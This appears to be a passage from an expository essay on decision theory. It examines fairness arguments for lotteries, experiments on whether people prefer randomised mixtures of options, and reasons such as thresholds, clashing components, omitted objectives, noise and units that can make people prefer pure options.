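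In 1975 Harsanyi replied that lotteries do not create equal allocations. As Segal summarises the point in *Randomization and fairness axioms and objections*, one person still ends up with everything and the other with nothing. Harsanyi also asked why a bureaucratic lottery should be fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature". Birth and life history have already distributed talents and needs at random, so on his view an official lottery adds no fairness.

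The first reply shows that the toss does not equalise outcomes, but Diamond's claim was about equal chances. The two sides disagree on the moral question of whether chances matter apart from outcomes. The dispute continues. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024) argue in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* that welfare analysis based on Harsanyi's weighted sum may overlook important distributional considerations.

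### A welfare function that favours the coin

Epstein and Segal keep expected utility for each person but replace independence at the level of society with two axioms:

- Mixture symmetry: if society is indifferent between P and Q, it is also indifferent between a lottery that favours P by some margin and one that favours Q by the same margin. Chew, Epstein and Segal (1991), in *Mixture Symmetry and Quadratic Utility*, had introduced this condition as a weaker relative of betweenness.
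- Randomisation preference: if society is indifferent between P and Q, but one person strictly prefers P and another strictly prefers Q, an even lottery over the two is strictly better than either.

Together with continuity and the stronger Pareto condition, these axioms hold exactly when social welfare is a quadratic function of people's expected utilities, rises with each of them, and is strictly quasi-concave. For two people with expected utilities u₁ and u₂ that are not negative, one such function is

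W = λ(u₁² + u₂²) + 2u₁u₂, with 0 ≤ λ < 1.

At λ = 0, W is twice the product of the two utilities, which has the same form as the athlete's x × y, with two people's utilities in place of fitness and strength. As λ approaches 1, W approaches (u₁ + u₂)², which gives the same ranking as Harsanyi's unweighted sum. At λ = ½, giving the good to Robbie scores ½, a fair coin toss scores ¾, and a coin that gives either person a two-thirds chance scores about 0.72.

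W is applied to expected utilities, so Epstein and Segal average first and score afterwards, as SER does. Their preference for randomising also disappears when individuals' interests don't conflict. If all the individuals rank lotteries as society does, they are all indifferent whenever society is, so the second axiom never applies. If goods are divisible and people dislike risk, the planner can usually do as well by dividing the goods as by tossing a coin.

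### Tossing the coin again

Suppose the planner tosses the coin and Robbie wins. If the planner now applies W afresh with λ = ½, giving Robbie the good scores ½ and tossing again scores ¾. The planner therefore tosses again, faces the same choice after every toss, and never hands over the good. *Assessing risky social situations* lists Roger Myerson, John Broome and Peter Hammond among those who have criticised the fairness argument on these grounds.

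The criticism assumes consequentialism in the decision theorist's narrow sense, that a choice depends only on what can still happen. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, rejects this assumption for people whose preferences break independence. On his account, a risk that someone has borne has been consumed but is still relevant. Bobbie has already used his half-chance, so he no longer has an equal claim.

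Epstein and Segal turn this into a rule. After the first toss, the planner compares the remaining options by the value of the whole plan, including the branch that did not happen. If Robbie wins the first toss, stopping means each person had a chance of ½, which scores ¾. Tossing again means Robbie had a chance of ¼ and Bobbie ¾, which scores about 0.69, so the planner stops.

They give another example, in which the planner is tempted to compensate the loser. Two people share two units of money and one indivisible unit of health. Health adds 10 to a person's utility, one unit of money adds 2 and two units add 3, and welfare is the product of the two utilities. The best plan is to toss a coin for health and split the money equally, which gives each person an expected utility of 7 and a product of 49. But once someone has won the health, giving all the money to the loser scores higher under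 the original function, because 10 × 3 is greater than 12 × 2. If the planner always did this, each person's expected utility would fall to 6.5 and the product to 42.25. Under the updated function, u₁u₂ + 12u₁ + 2u₂, where person 1 is the winner, the equal split scores 172 and compensating the loser scores 156.

The rule removes the inconsistency, but it gives more weight to the person who has already won. That makes sense if the original toss was fair and everyone treats it as final. Someone who cares about how people end up will find the extra weight perverse.

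Epstein and Segal answer Harsanyi's biological lottery with the same rule. Suppose genetic engineering could redistribute genes at random among people already born. Those people's genes were already assigned by chance once, so a second draw may lower welfare, just as a second toss does. Harsanyi's weighted sum ranks keeping the first draw and ordering another equally. The weakness in Epstein and Segal's answer is that the case for any particular lottery depends on when history begins, which their axioms leave open. If it begins before birth, everyone has already had a fair chance, but if it begins this morning, nobody has had a chance yet.

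### Hedging when probabilities are unknown

All these lotteries have known probabilities. Suppose instead that an urn holds ten red and black balls, and all a person knows is that between three and seven are red. She wins a prize for naming the colour of the ball drawn. In 1961 the decision theorist Howard Raiffa pointed out that she can remove the uncertainty about her chances by tossing a fair coin to choose the colour. If r balls are red, her chance of winning is

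½ × r/10 + ½ × (10 − r)/10 = ½,

whatever r is. Raiffa meant this as a criticism of people who pay to avoid unknown odds, as in Daniel Ellsberg's thought experiments of that year, since a coin would give them known odds for nothing.

The argument also gives a reason to strictly prefer a lottery. *Ambiguity Aversion With Three Outcomes Comment* lists two theories that David Schmeidler published in 1989, one of them with Itzhak Gilboa, among the responses to Ellsberg. In the theory with Gilboa, a person judges each bet by its lowest expected utility over a set of possible probabilities. The bets on red and black are then worth 0.3 each, while the coin toss is worth 0.5. Schmeidler defined aversion to uncertainty as the condition that a mixture of two equally good bets is at least as good as either, which is convexity again. Someone who assigns a single probability to red gains nothing from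 the coin toss, because if she finds the two bets equally good, she already puts her chance of winning either one at one half.

Bradley and Stefánsson trace both this preference and Diamond's to a wish to even out chances, across states of the world in one case and across people in the other. Both preferences also run into difficulty once the coin has been tossed. If it comes up red, the person holds an ordinary bet on red, worth 0.3 in the worst case, and would like to toss again. She gains from the toss only if she values the toss and the bet as one plan. Schmeidler's formal set-up avoids this problem because the coin is tossed after the ball has been drawn but while it is still hidden, so the toss gives an even chance of winning whichever colour the ball is.

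With known probabilities and no rival claims, the case for randomising is much weaker. O'Callaghan, in *Context and Decision*, imagines a planner who will know the probability of a flood and must decide whether to evacuate. He sees no obvious benefit in considering "evacuate with probability one half". In rock-paper-scissors, by contrast, a player who always shows rock loses to anyone who foresees it, while one who picks at random breaks even on average. This gain is compatible with independence, because randomising changes what the opponent does. Against a fixed opponent, a mixed strategy is worth only the average of the pure strategies in it.

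### Which preferences lead to a sure loss

Defenders of expected utility used to claim that anyone who violates independence could "make book against himself", accepting a series of trades that leaves him worse off for certain. Green (1987) examined this claim for lotteries over money in *"Making book against oneself," the Independence Axiom, and Nonlinear Utility Theory*. In the paper's model, an outsider who knows a person's preferences offers her lotteries that resolve in stages and can propose a new swap after each stage. She accepts any swap that she likes at least as much as what she currently holds.

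Suppose a person values two lotteries, F and G, at $10 each, but values a coin toss between them at $11. She pays $11 for the toss, receives F or G, and sells it back for $10, so she loses $1 however the coin lands. Green proves that a loss of this kind is possible whenever a person ranks some mixture above both of its parts, meaning that her preferences are not quasi-convex.

Suppose she dislikes mixtures, so that the toss is worth only $9 to her. If she starts with a certain sum, no series of swaps she accepts can leave her with a result that is never better and sometimes worse. But if she already owns the toss, the outsider can offer her G whichever way the coin lands, for a small fee, and she accepts. If the coin comes up for F, he offers her F instead and refunds the fee, which she also accepts, since F is as good to her as G. If it comes up for G, he keeps the fee. She ends up with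 her original gamble, minus the fee half the time. This works only if the outsider makes his first offer before the coin lands and can see which way it lands.

| Preference over lotteries | Coin toss between equals | Loss possible from some certain sum? | Loss possible from some risky holding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Equally good | No | No |
| Betweenness without independence | Equally good | No | Yes |
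| Strict dislike of mixtures | Worse | No | Yes |
| Strict liking for mixtures | Better | Yes | Yes |

Green concludes that the argument strongly supports quasi-convexity and gives only qualified support to full independence. The argument counts most against strict convexity, since a person who likes mixtures can lose money when starting with only a guaranteed sum.

The result depends on how she chooses over time. Green's subject judges each swap by the same preferences, ignoring both the branches that did not happen and the offers still to come. Bradley and Stefánsson call such a chooser myopic and describe two alternatives. A sophisticated chooser foresees that she will sell F or G for $10, so she refuses to give up $11 for the toss. She avoids the loss but goes without the mixture she wanted. A resolute chooser judges each swap by its effect on the original plan, as Epstein and Segal's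 planner does. Every swap she accepts leaves that plan at least as good as before, so she can never end up with something certain to be worse than what she started with.

*Money-Pump Arguments* sets a stricter standard, under which the agent must end up paying for something she could have kept for free, even though she knew in advance what decisions she would face. Green's trades against the person who likes mixtures do not meet this standard, because she could decline the first trade if she foresaw the second.

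## Measuring people's attitudes to mixtures

Purchase records are the most plentiful evidence about preferences, but they cannot show that someone dislikes averaged outcomes. So researchers who want to measure attitudes to mixtures have to design the menus of options themselves. Most who have done this have studied lotteries over money.

### The limits of shopping data

Suppose a shopper chooses one bundle of goods under each of several budgets, each with fixed prices. If she always prefers having more, each purchase shows that she likes the bundle at least as much as anything else she could afford, and strictly more than anything cheaper. Her choices are consistent if these comparisons never form a cycle that includes a strict preference. Afriat's theorem says that any consistent set of choices fits an increasing, concave utility function under which each purchase was the best she could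 afford.

The proof constructs the function. Let xᵢ be the bundle in purchase i, and let cᵢ(z) be the cost of any bundle z at the prices of that purchase. If the record is consistent, there is a score Uᵢ and a positive weight λᵢ for each purchase such that, for every i and j,

Uⱼ ≤ Uᵢ + λᵢ[cᵢ(xⱼ) − cᵢ(xᵢ)].

The utility of a bundle z is then the lowest of the values Uᵢ + λᵢ[cᵢ(z) − cᵢ(xᵢ)]. Each value is linear in z, so their minimum is concave. The bundle xᵢ has utility Uᵢ, and no bundle the shopper could have bought instead has a higher utility.

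Suppose the earlier shopper, whose real utility is x² + y², has 4 to spend. When x costs 1 and y costs 2, she buys (4, 0). With the prices swapped, she buys (0, 4). The concave function min{x + 2y, 2x + y} also explains both purchases, because each has a value of 4, the highest available in its budget. But the concave function ranks the average, (2, 2), above both purchases, with a value of 6, while her real utility ranks it below both, at 8 compared with 16. Her purchases can't show which function is right, because (2, 2) costs 6 at both sets of prices and she can't afford it.

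Observing the shopper's purchases under more budgets would not show that she likes a mixture less than both of its ends. Let M be a mixture of P and Q, so its cost is a weighted average of theirs. If she buys P when M would have been cheaper, Q would have been cheaper still, so her purchase also shows that she prefers P to Q. By the same reasoning, buying Q when M would have been cheaper shows that she prefers Q to P. Showing that M is worse than both P and Q would require both purchases, and a consistent shopper cannot make both. Afriat's theorem extends this reasoning to longer chains of purchases.

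### Finding a tie and offering the average

A researcher can avoid the problem by offering a choice between M and P, and then a separate choice between M and Q. Someone who strictly prefers P to M and Q to M does not have convex preferences. The test is most sensitive when P and Q are equally good, because otherwise the person may prefer M to the worse option only because M contains some of the better one.

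A researcher can find two equally good options with a price list, a column of choices in which one amount rises from row to row. The athlete from the gym might choose between A = (4, 1) and (1, y) for rising values of y. If she switches away from A at y = 4, she values A and B = (1, 4) about equally, and the researcher offers her their average, (2.5, 2.5).

An error in finding the point where someone is indifferent between two options can look like an attitude to mixtures. Suppose a person's real utility is x + y, so she is neutral about mixtures, but she switches from A = (4, 1) to (1, y) only when y reaches 4.4, instead of at 4. The average of A and (1, 4.4) is (2.5, 2.7), which scores 5.2. She prefers it to A, which scores 5, but not to (1, 4.4), which scores 5.4. A researcher who compares the average only with A would wrongly conclude that she likes mixtures. To show a strict liking,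 the researcher has to find that she prefers the average to both options.

The same design works for lotteries, with a coin toss between the two tied options in place of their average.

### Sliders and repeated questions

Another way to study lotteries is to let people build the mixture they want. Feldman and Rehbeck gave 144 students at the University of California, San Diego, 79 tasks with a slider. Each slider ran from a lottery between $2 and $30 to either $10 for certain or a lottery with some chance of $10. As a student moved the slider, a pie chart showed the overall chances of the three prizes. Students confirmed each choice by typing in the slider's position, and the researchers paid each student for one decision drawn at random.

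Someone who maximises expected utility should choose one end of the slider unless she is indifferent along its whole length. Because her lines of equal preference are parallel, she can be indifferent only on sliders with one particular trade-off between the chances of the best and worst prizes. But mixtures made up 44.6% of all choices. 136 of the students chose a mixture at least once, 131 chose mixtures at more than one trade-off, and expected utility fitted the choices of only one student.

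A slider makes it easy to choose a mixture by accident. Only 14 of the 144 students made choices that all fitted a stable preference that always favours better chances. Feldman and Rehbeck therefore compared the students with two sets of simulated subjects, who either stayed near the middle of the slider or chose positions at random. They scored each subject by the largest number of choices that a single preference could explain. Every student scored higher than 95% of the simulated subjects who stayed near the middle, and 141 scored higher than 95% of those who chose at random. So the students' choices contained errors but also information about their preferences.

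The students then answered two questions three times each, without the option of choosing a mixture. One question offered a lottery with a 90% chance of $10 and a 10% chance of $30, or a lottery with a 35% chance of $30 and a 65% chance of $2. A student who likes mixtures can create one by varying her answers. The share of a student's answers that went to each lottery correlated with the mixture she had chosen on the matching slider, at 0.42 for one question and 0.33 for the other. This is only suggestive evidence that people who choose mixtures also randomise their answers, because there were just two questions, each asked three times.

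Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva also repeated lottery questions in an earlier experiment, *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (2017). Adeney (2026) reports in *Motivating Mixtures* that 71% of Agranov and Ortoleva's participants gave different answers to the same question when it was repeated in a row, and 90% did when other questions came in between. The answers given in a row are more informative, because participants had little time to forget the question or change their tastes.

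Asking someone the same question repeatedly can show that they like mixtures, but not that they dislike them. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* that people who dislike mixtures can give the same answer every time. People who are neutral about mixtures and prefer one of the options can do the same. Sliders have the same limitation, because both groups would choose one end of the slider.

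### Mixing in a worse option

People also randomise when one option is plainly better. In *Stable Randomization*, Agranov, Healy and Nielsen had 84 subjects make each of a series of choices 20 times on one screen, then rolled a die to decide which of the 20 answers would count. In one set of questions, subjects chose between two bets on a ball drawn from a cage of 20. One bet might pay $25 on balls 1 to 16 and $5 on the rest, while the other would pay $25 only on balls 17 to 20. The first is better for anyone who prefers more money to less, because it has an 80% chance of paying $25 and the second has a 20% chance.

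A subject counted as mixing on a question if they gave the same answer fewer than 18 times out of 20. There were four kinds of task, including choices between a gamble and a sure $15 and two kinds of simple game. Between 64% and 76% of subjects mixed in each kind, while 52% mixed in all four and 17% in none.

A convex preference over lotteries cannot explain mixing with the worse bet. Subjects who mixed in the 80% question chose the better bet 15.5 times out of 20 on average. This gave them about a 66.5% chance of winning $25 instead of 80%, and lowered their expected earnings by about $2.70. Anyone who ranks lotteries by their final chances and prefers better chances would choose the better bet all 20 times.

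Agranov and colleagues tested other explanations in further experiments. Some subjects might have believed that a high ball was due after a low one, so one version used a single ball to settle all 20 bets. Mixing hardly changed. In another version, subjects answered one repetition at a time and learned after each whether it was the one that counted. Mixing with the worse bet fell by more than 20 percentage points to around 40%, and it stayed there when the same subjects returned to answering all 20 at once. Mixing between the gamble and the sure $15 did not fall.

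Some mixing with a worse option therefore seems to be a mistake that people can learn to avoid. Mixing between a gamble and a sure sum is harder to dismiss as a mistake, because there is no obviously right answer and the change in format made no difference. Subjects also mixed just as much in an online version whose instructions hinted that the researchers wanted them not to.

How the bets are set out may matter too. The worse bet above still pays more on four of the 20 balls, whereas Agranov and Ortoleva found no mixing when one lottery paid at least as much as the other in every outcome. But Adeney cites a 2024 experiment by John Rehbeck and Sean Stelnicki in which participants could mix two sums of money, and more than 70% of the mixtures they made included some chance of getting the smaller sum. If people will randomise between a larger and a smaller sum, a mixed answer is poor evidence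 that they like the mixture.

### Offering people their own mixtures

Someone might choose a mixture because it is the best lottery available, because she prefers one of the lotteries but sometimes makes mistakes, or because she cannot tell which she prefers. Adeney tried to distinguish between these explanations by offering people the mixtures they had built.

Adeney recruited 900 people online in July and August 2025, with 300 in each of three versions of the experiment. The analysis covers the 676 who passed both comprehension questions and did not skip a whole part. In Part 1, participants saw 12 pairs of lotteries with prizes from $8 to $18 and average payouts of about $12 or $14. They used a slider with steps of one tenth to build their preferred mixture of each pair. In Part 2, the slider ran between one of these mixtures and one of the two lotteries in it.

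The second version had the same Part 2 questions, but participants were told beforehand that each question would include a "preferred lottery" that they had specified or that had been chosen for them. In the third version, participants chose between the two lotteries ten times instead of using a slider, and their answers determined the mixture. In every version, participants could skip a question and accept a mixture that the computer picked at random and did not show them.

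Let a be the weight someone gave the original lottery in Part 1, and b the weight she gave it against the mixture in Part 2.

- **Convex preferences.** If she built the mixture because she liked it best, it is still her best choice in Part 2, where every lottery on the slider was already available in Part 1. She should therefore put no weight on the original lottery, so b = 0. Adeney also accepts b = 0.1, because the slider is coarse.
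- **Noisy choice.** Suppose the weights reflect how often she would choose each lottery, and her errors favour neither. A lottery with more than half the weight is then the one she prefers. Suppose also that she ranks the mixture strictly between the two originals, as betweenness requires. The lottery she prefers is then better than the mixture too, and the other is worse than the mixture. So a and b should be on the same side of one half.

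Random answers would satisfy either condition some of the time, so Adeney simulated two null hypotheses to show what the data would look like if neither explanation were true. The naive null draws the weights in both parts at random. The empirical null keeps the pattern of weights that participants chose in Part 1 and draws only the Part 2 weights at random. The table covers pairs of answers in which the participant built a real mixture in Part 1 and answered both questions. This excludes about half the Part 1 answers in the slider version, which put all the weight on one lottery.

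| Version | Fits convex preferences | Fits noisy choice | Fits neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slider | 14.8% | 75.7% | 20.2% |
| Slider, with information | 23.7% | 75.7% | 18.4% |
| Ten repeated choices | 11.4% | 78.4% | 19.0% |
| Naive null | 18.2% | 59.6% | 32.3% |
| Empirical null, for the slider | 18.2% | 68.5% | 25.3% |

The rows add up to more than 100% because some pairs fit both explanations. In the slider version, about 4% of pairs fit convex preferences but not noisy choice.

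Adeney concludes that noisy choice is the main reason people mix. In the slider version, convex preferences fitted significantly fewer pairs than expected if people had answered at random. But when participants knew that their own mixtures would reappear, convex preferences fitted significantly more pairs than under either null. Without this information, some people may not have recognised their mixtures. The words "preferred lottery" may also have encouraged participants to choose their own mixtures.

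The figure of 75.7% overstates the support for noisy choice. Adeney counts a pair as fitting noisy choice whenever the participant split the weight equally in Part 1, whatever the participant did in Part 2. Equal splits make up 30.6% of the pairs in the slider version. Among the rest, noisy choice fits about 65%, compared with 54.5% for random answers. The empirical null allows for the equal splits, and the difference from it is still significant but only about seven percentage points.

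The test also allows for errors if choice is noisy, but hardly at all if preferences are convex. Suppose someone's favourite lottery is an even mixture of F and G, but she accidentally builds one with 70% F and 30% G. Part 2 then offers her this mixture and G, and she puts about 30% of the weight on G to get back to the even mixture. She likes mixtures and has corrected her mistake, but the test counts her answers as noisy choice because G has less than half the weight in both parts and more than a tenth in Part 2.

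A different result supports Adeney's conclusion more strongly. On average, participants in the slider version put only 45% of the weight in Part 2 on the mixture. If most people liked their mixtures and made occasional errors, this average should have been well above half.

Adeney found little sign that people mixed because they could not tell which lottery they preferred. Someone who skips a question in Part 1 for this reason should also skip the related question in Part 2, which is at least as hard. But participants who skipped the first question answered the second 76% of the time. Adeney acknowledges that the skipping rate may understate uncertainty, because people tend to answer questions even when they are unsure.

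Someone designing a policy based on people's mixed answers needs to know why they gave them. If the answers are noisy, Adeney suggests giving people the option they choose most often. But if people like the mixture itself, this would deny them what they wanted.

### How much people value a mixture

McGranaghan and colleagues measured how much people value mixtures instead of letting people build them. In October 2022, they gave 2,102 online participants price lists to find the prize that would make a gamble as good as a sure sum. In one set of questions, the sure sum was $15 and the gamble had a 50% chance of a larger prize. On average, the prize had to be about $38 for participants to value the two equally.

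The participants also valued a mixture that gave them an 80% chance of getting the $15 and a 20% chance of playing the gamble, so they had a 10% chance of the larger prize and a 10% chance of nothing. Expected utility and betweenness both imply that the prize that makes this mixture as good as the sure $15 should also be $38. On average, participants needed only about $29. With a prize of $38, they would therefore prefer the mixture to both the sure $15 and the gamble.

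McGranaghan and colleagues repeated the comparison with 20 combinations of probabilities. People liked the mixture most when the gamble was unlikely to pay and made up a small share of the mixture. With an 80% chance of the prize and an 80% share for the gamble, the average valuations were almost equal, at about $41 each, so a single test at those values would not have detected the liking for mixtures.

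Valuations help separate preferences from errors. If people overstate a value as often as they understate it, the errors cancel in the average. Errors may not cancel when researchers compare choices, because people may make more errors in one choice than in the other. McGranaghan and colleagues also asked for some of the valuations twice, with at least three other tasks in between. If the errors in the two answers are independent, any correlation between the answers across people reflects real preferences. By this estimate, differences in preferences accounted for about a quarter of the variation in people's measured liking for mixtures, and noise accounted for the rest. The average is therefore much more reliable than a measurement of any one person.

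These results seem to conflict with Adeney's, but the two experiments used different mixtures. McGranaghan and colleagues always mixed a sure sum with a gamble, which let people take a little of the gamble's risk while keeping a good chance of winning something. In the example above, the gamble gives a 50% chance of winning something, and the mixture gives 90%. Adeney mixed two lotteries in which everyone won at least $8. People may like mixtures of a sure sum and a gamble without liking mixtures in general.

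Older experiments also gave varying results. Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho reviewed tests of betweenness and added their own in *Violations of the Betweenness Axiom and Nonlinearity in Probability* (1994), and Pavlo Blavatskyy updated the review in 2006. According to McGranaghan and colleagues, both reviews conclude that people often violate betweenness, but some studies found more liking for mixtures and others more dislike.

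### Lotteries over who gets what

People also randomise when the prize isn't money. Agranov and colleagues cite experiments by Nadja Dwenger and others (2018), in which about a third of subjects randomised over consumer goods or over the rankings they submitted in university applications. They also cite a 2020 study by Zhang and Zhong, which found that people randomise between charities to cope with having too many to choose from.

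A lottery between charities determines who receives the money, like the coin toss in Diamond's example. But a donor may choose the lottery to avoid a difficult decision, while Diamond's planner tosses a coin because both people have an equal claim. To distinguish these motives, an experimenter could ask participants to give an indivisible prize to one of two strangers, and offer to toss a coin instead for a small fee. Someone who is indifferent between the strangers and obeys the independence axiom would not pay. The experimenter could let other participants pay to have the prize go to whichever stranger comes first in the alphabet. If participants pay as much for this as for the coin, they probably want to avoid deciding. If they pay more for the coin, they seem to value giving both strangers a chance.

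### From money to several objectives

The money experiments test attitudes to lotteries over lotteries. They cannot show whether people have convex preferences over objective vectors, because when there is only one objective and more of it is always better, preferences over sure amounts are automatically convex.

The evidence is more relevant when the options are lotteries, as when a hospital is deciding whether to assign treatments at random. It gives reason to doubt that expected utility describes how people would choose, but it does not justify assuming that they want randomisation, because part of the mixing is error and the rest depends on the lotteries involved. The prizes were also small, and nobody had to trade one objective against another.

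The methods for measuring attitudes to mixtures carry over to problems with several objectives better than the results do. Researchers can use price lists for any objective that comes in amounts, and they can repeat questions to estimate how much of an answer is noise.

### A short elicitation procedure

The following procedure adapts the price-list method to two objectives. The numbers are for the athlete.

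1. Explain what the mixture delivers. Describe the combined class as the same every time, and the coin toss as a toss before each session. Say whether the choice covers one session or a whole season.
2. Find a tie. Offer A = (4, 1) against (1, y), with y rising from row to row, and record where the athlete switches. If she switches at y = 4, the average of the two tied options is (2.5, 2.5).
3. Find out how good a balanced option has to be. Offer A against (2.5, z), with z rising, and record the switch. If she switches below 2.5, she likes the average more than A. With the utility function x × y she would switch at 1.6, with x + y at 2.5, and with x² + y² at about 3.3.
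4. Ask about the coin toss separately. Offer a toss between A and (1, 4) against a sure (4, w), with w rising. A switch at w = 1 means she is neutral about the toss, a higher switch means she likes it, and a lower one means she dislikes it.
5. Repeat every list after at least three other questions. If the two answers to the same list differ by more than the effect in step 3 or 4, collect more answers before drawing a conclusion.
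6. Try other starting vectors and unequal shares. Someone can like the average of one pair and dislike the average of another.

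## What a preference for pure options reveals

Suppose the athlete prefers both A = (4, 1) and B = (1, 4) to the combined class, which is worth a sure (2.5, 2.5). No convex preference fits both comparisons, but her answers don't show why she dislikes the class, and the right utility function depends on the reason. She may only dislike changing equipment halfway through, in which case the gym can move the treadmill next to the weights, and a function that penalises balanced training would misrepresent her preferences. But if balanced training really is worth less to her, the function x × y would be wrong.

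### Thresholds and increasing returns

*Slices and Lumps* (Fennell, 2019) uses bridges to introduce what economists call lumpy goods, since half a bridge is useless. Fennell cites Michael Taylor and Hugh Ward, who observed that some goods, such as bridges and railway lines, are useful only in large lumps.

A lumpy good, such as a bridge, can make preferences non-convex when the money for it has another use. Suppose a town has $10 million, exactly the price of a bridge, and likes the bridge as much as keeping the money. Halfway between these options is half a bridge and $5 million, which is worth only $5 million to the town because half a bridge is useless. If the money had no other use, the bridge would not violate convexity, since half a bridge is no worse than no bridge.

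Thresholds also occur in nature. Fennell (2021), in *Visibility and Indivisibility*, mentions the minimum population a species needs to survive. If that minimum is 50 animals, a reserve with room for 60 can save either of two species but will lose both if it keeps 30 of each.

The halfway option can still have some value. If the town could use its half-bridge as a viewing platform worth $2 million, the halfway plan would be worth $7 million, less than either pure option. *Beware unfinished bridges*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies the idea to half-hearted measures against covid, which had some value but much less than measures strong enough to eradicate the virus might have had.

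Increasing returns have a similar effect without a threshold. Under x² + y², raising an amount from 1 to 2 adds 3 to the score, and raising it from 3 to 4 adds 7. Putting the whole total into one objective therefore gives a higher score than splitting it between two.

Doubling every amount helps distinguish a threshold from steadily increasing returns. With $20 million, the town can either build two bridges at different crossings or keep all the money. The average of these options is now one complete bridge and $10 million. If the second bridge is as valuable as the first, this average is as good as either extreme, so the town no longer dislikes it. Under x² + y², doubling the amounts multiplies every score by four, so the ranking stays the same.

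### Components that spoil each other

Two things can each be good on their own but worse in combination. Suppose a sauce with x grams of mint and y grams of garlic has quality x + y − ½xy, where the last term is the quality lost because the flavours clash. A sauce with 4 grams of mint and 1 gram of garlic scores 3, as does one with 1 gram of mint and 4 grams of garlic. A sauce with 2.5 grams of each scores only 1.875.

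Keeping the ingredients apart shows why the mixture scored worse. If the cook serves the mint and the garlic in separate bowls, the damage from mixing them disappears and all three recipes score 5. Separation would not help the town, because half a bridge is no more useful when the remaining $5 million is in a different account.

The cook would also improve the balanced sauce by leaving out the garlic, which raises its score from 1.875 to 2.5, because the cook dislikes having both ingredients in it. Someone with increasing returns dislikes the average because it contains too little of each thing, so she would never discard part of it.

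### An objective left off the list

The athlete may care about something that her objective vectors leave out. Suppose she is happy with any proportion of fitness to strength, but also gives an uninterrupted session a value of 1. With this third objective included, A is (4, 1, 1), B is (1, 4, 1) and the combined class is (2.5, 2.5, 0). These add up to 6, 6 and 5. The true average of A and B, which the gym doesn't offer, is (2.5, 2.5, 1). It also scores 6, so her preferences are convex after all.

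She can show that the interruption is the cause by trying a class without an interruption. If the equipment is close enough together that she loses no time, the class should be as good as A or B. If the gym instead interrupted every session, all three options would score 5.

Fixed costs often lead people to prefer a pure option to a mixture. If a broker charges $5 for each fund a customer buys, $100 buys $95 worth of one fund but only $90 worth split across two. Heller and Starr's *Equilibrium with Non-convex Transactions Costs* analyses economies, with and without money, in which trading costs are non-convex.

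Commitment can also be an omitted objective. A running club and a weightlifting club might each offer coaching only to people who train for one sport. An athlete who splits her time gets no coaching, even if the gym arranges its equipment conveniently. If she values commitment, she should stop disliking the combined class once a coach agrees to take on people who attend it regularly.

This kind of explanation is easy to abuse, because someone can always invent another objective that makes a violation disappear. Redescribing outcomes raised the same problem in the dispute over fair lotteries. A designer should therefore add an objective only if changing it, while holding the others fixed, changes the person's choices.

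### Averages mistaken for gambles

A person may take "2.5 of each on average" to describe a gamble. An athlete with the utility function x × y would prefer a sure (2.5, 2.5) to A or B. But if she thinks half the classes deliver (5, 0) and the other half (0, 5), every class is worth 0 to her even though the average is still (2.5, 2.5), so she chooses A or B. That choice is sensible given the gamble she has in mind, but it doesn't show that she prefers A or B to a sure (2.5, 2.5). To rule out this interpretation, the gym can let her try several classes or show her that each one delivers the same result.

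She may also prefer a pure option because she values certainty. Suppose she scores outcomes with x × y, averages the scores, and subtracts half a point when the outcome is uncertain. A and B then score 4 each, and a coin toss between them scores 3.5. She might make the same deduction for a new class whose results she doesn't yet trust.

The gym can test this by making every option uncertain. If it cancels one session in ten whatever she chooses, and a cancelled session is worth 0, then A, B and the coin toss all score 3.1, so the pure options lose their advantage. However, people may not feel this attraction. In the price-list experiment of McGranaghan and colleagues, participants on average valued a mixture of a sure sum and a gamble more than the sure sum.

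### Noise

The athlete may reject the class in both comparisons without disliking it. If she is indifferent among A, B and the class, and guesses whenever someone asks her to choose, she has a one-in-four chance of rejecting the class both times. If she instead forms one mistaken impression of each option and uses the same impressions in both comparisons, the chance is one in three, because each option is equally likely to come last.

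If she answers both questions on three occasions, with independent errors each time, the chance that the class loses every comparison falls to 1 in 64, or 1 in 27 if the errors are in her impressions. The earlier methods for estimating noise from repeated answers also apply. If everyone in a group is indifferent, about as many people should rank the class first as last, so a large surplus who rank it last is evidence of real dislike.

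Checking for noise and misunderstanding before changing the options makes sense, because both checks take little effort and neither requires a new class. Several causes can also operate at once. If removing the interruption halves the athlete's dislike, the other half still needs an explanation.

### Whether the units create the violation

A preference for pure options can also depend on how someone measures the objectives. Suppose x and y are the diameters, in decimetres, of a cheese pizza and a mushroom pizza, and a customer wants as much food as possible. The area of a pizza is proportional to the square of its diameter, so x² + y² ranks the orders correctly. The customer scores (4, 1) and (1, 4) at 17 each. The midpoint, two pizzas with a diameter of 2.5, scores 12.5 because it contains about 26% less food.

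Suppose we measure each pizza by the square of its diameter instead. The two original orders become (16, 1) and (1, 16), and the score is the sum of the two numbers. Halfway between them is (8.5, 8.5), which also scores 17, so the preferences are convex in these units. But (8.5, 8.5) means two pizzas with diameters of about 2.9, not 2.5. The new units change which order counts as the average, not how much the customer likes two pizzas of diameter 2.5.

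Which average matters depends on how the mixture is produced. If two customers buy the two original orders and divide every pizza equally, each gets the average area. If the restaurant offers pizzas of the average diameter, the customer gets less food. The athlete's class delivers 2.5 units of fitness and 2.5 of strength. If her utility is x² + y², rewriting it as a sum of squared quantities therefore removes the violation only formally, because she still ranks an available class below A and B.

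Units matter for lotteries too, but only under SER. A coin toss between the two pizza orders leads to the same meals in any units, and its score under ESR is 17. Under SER, its score is 12.5 if we average diameters and 17 if we average squared diameters. Richter and Rubinstein's criteria-based definition involves a similar choice, because the list of criteria determines which preferences count as convex.

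### Jumps from one extreme to the other

People who prefer pure options to mixtures often reveal it by how they respond to a small change in the trade-off between them. Suppose someone has ten hours a month to divide between running and lifting. An hour of running yields one unit of fitness, and an hour of lifting yields r units of strength. The table shows the best number of hours to spend running as r increases slightly.

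| Utility function | Running hours at r = 0.99 | Running hours at r = 1.01 |
|---|---|---|
| x × y | 5 | 5 |
| x + y | 10 | 0 |
| x² + y² | 10 | 0 |

With x² + y², running for all ten hours scores 100 and lifting for all ten scores 100r². The lifting score is about 98 when r = 0.99 and 102 when r = 1.01, so the person switches from all running to all lifting as r passes 1. When r = 1, the extremes tie at 100 and an even split scores only 50. If preferences are continuous and strictly convex and the hours can be divided freely, one division is always best, and it changes gradually with r.

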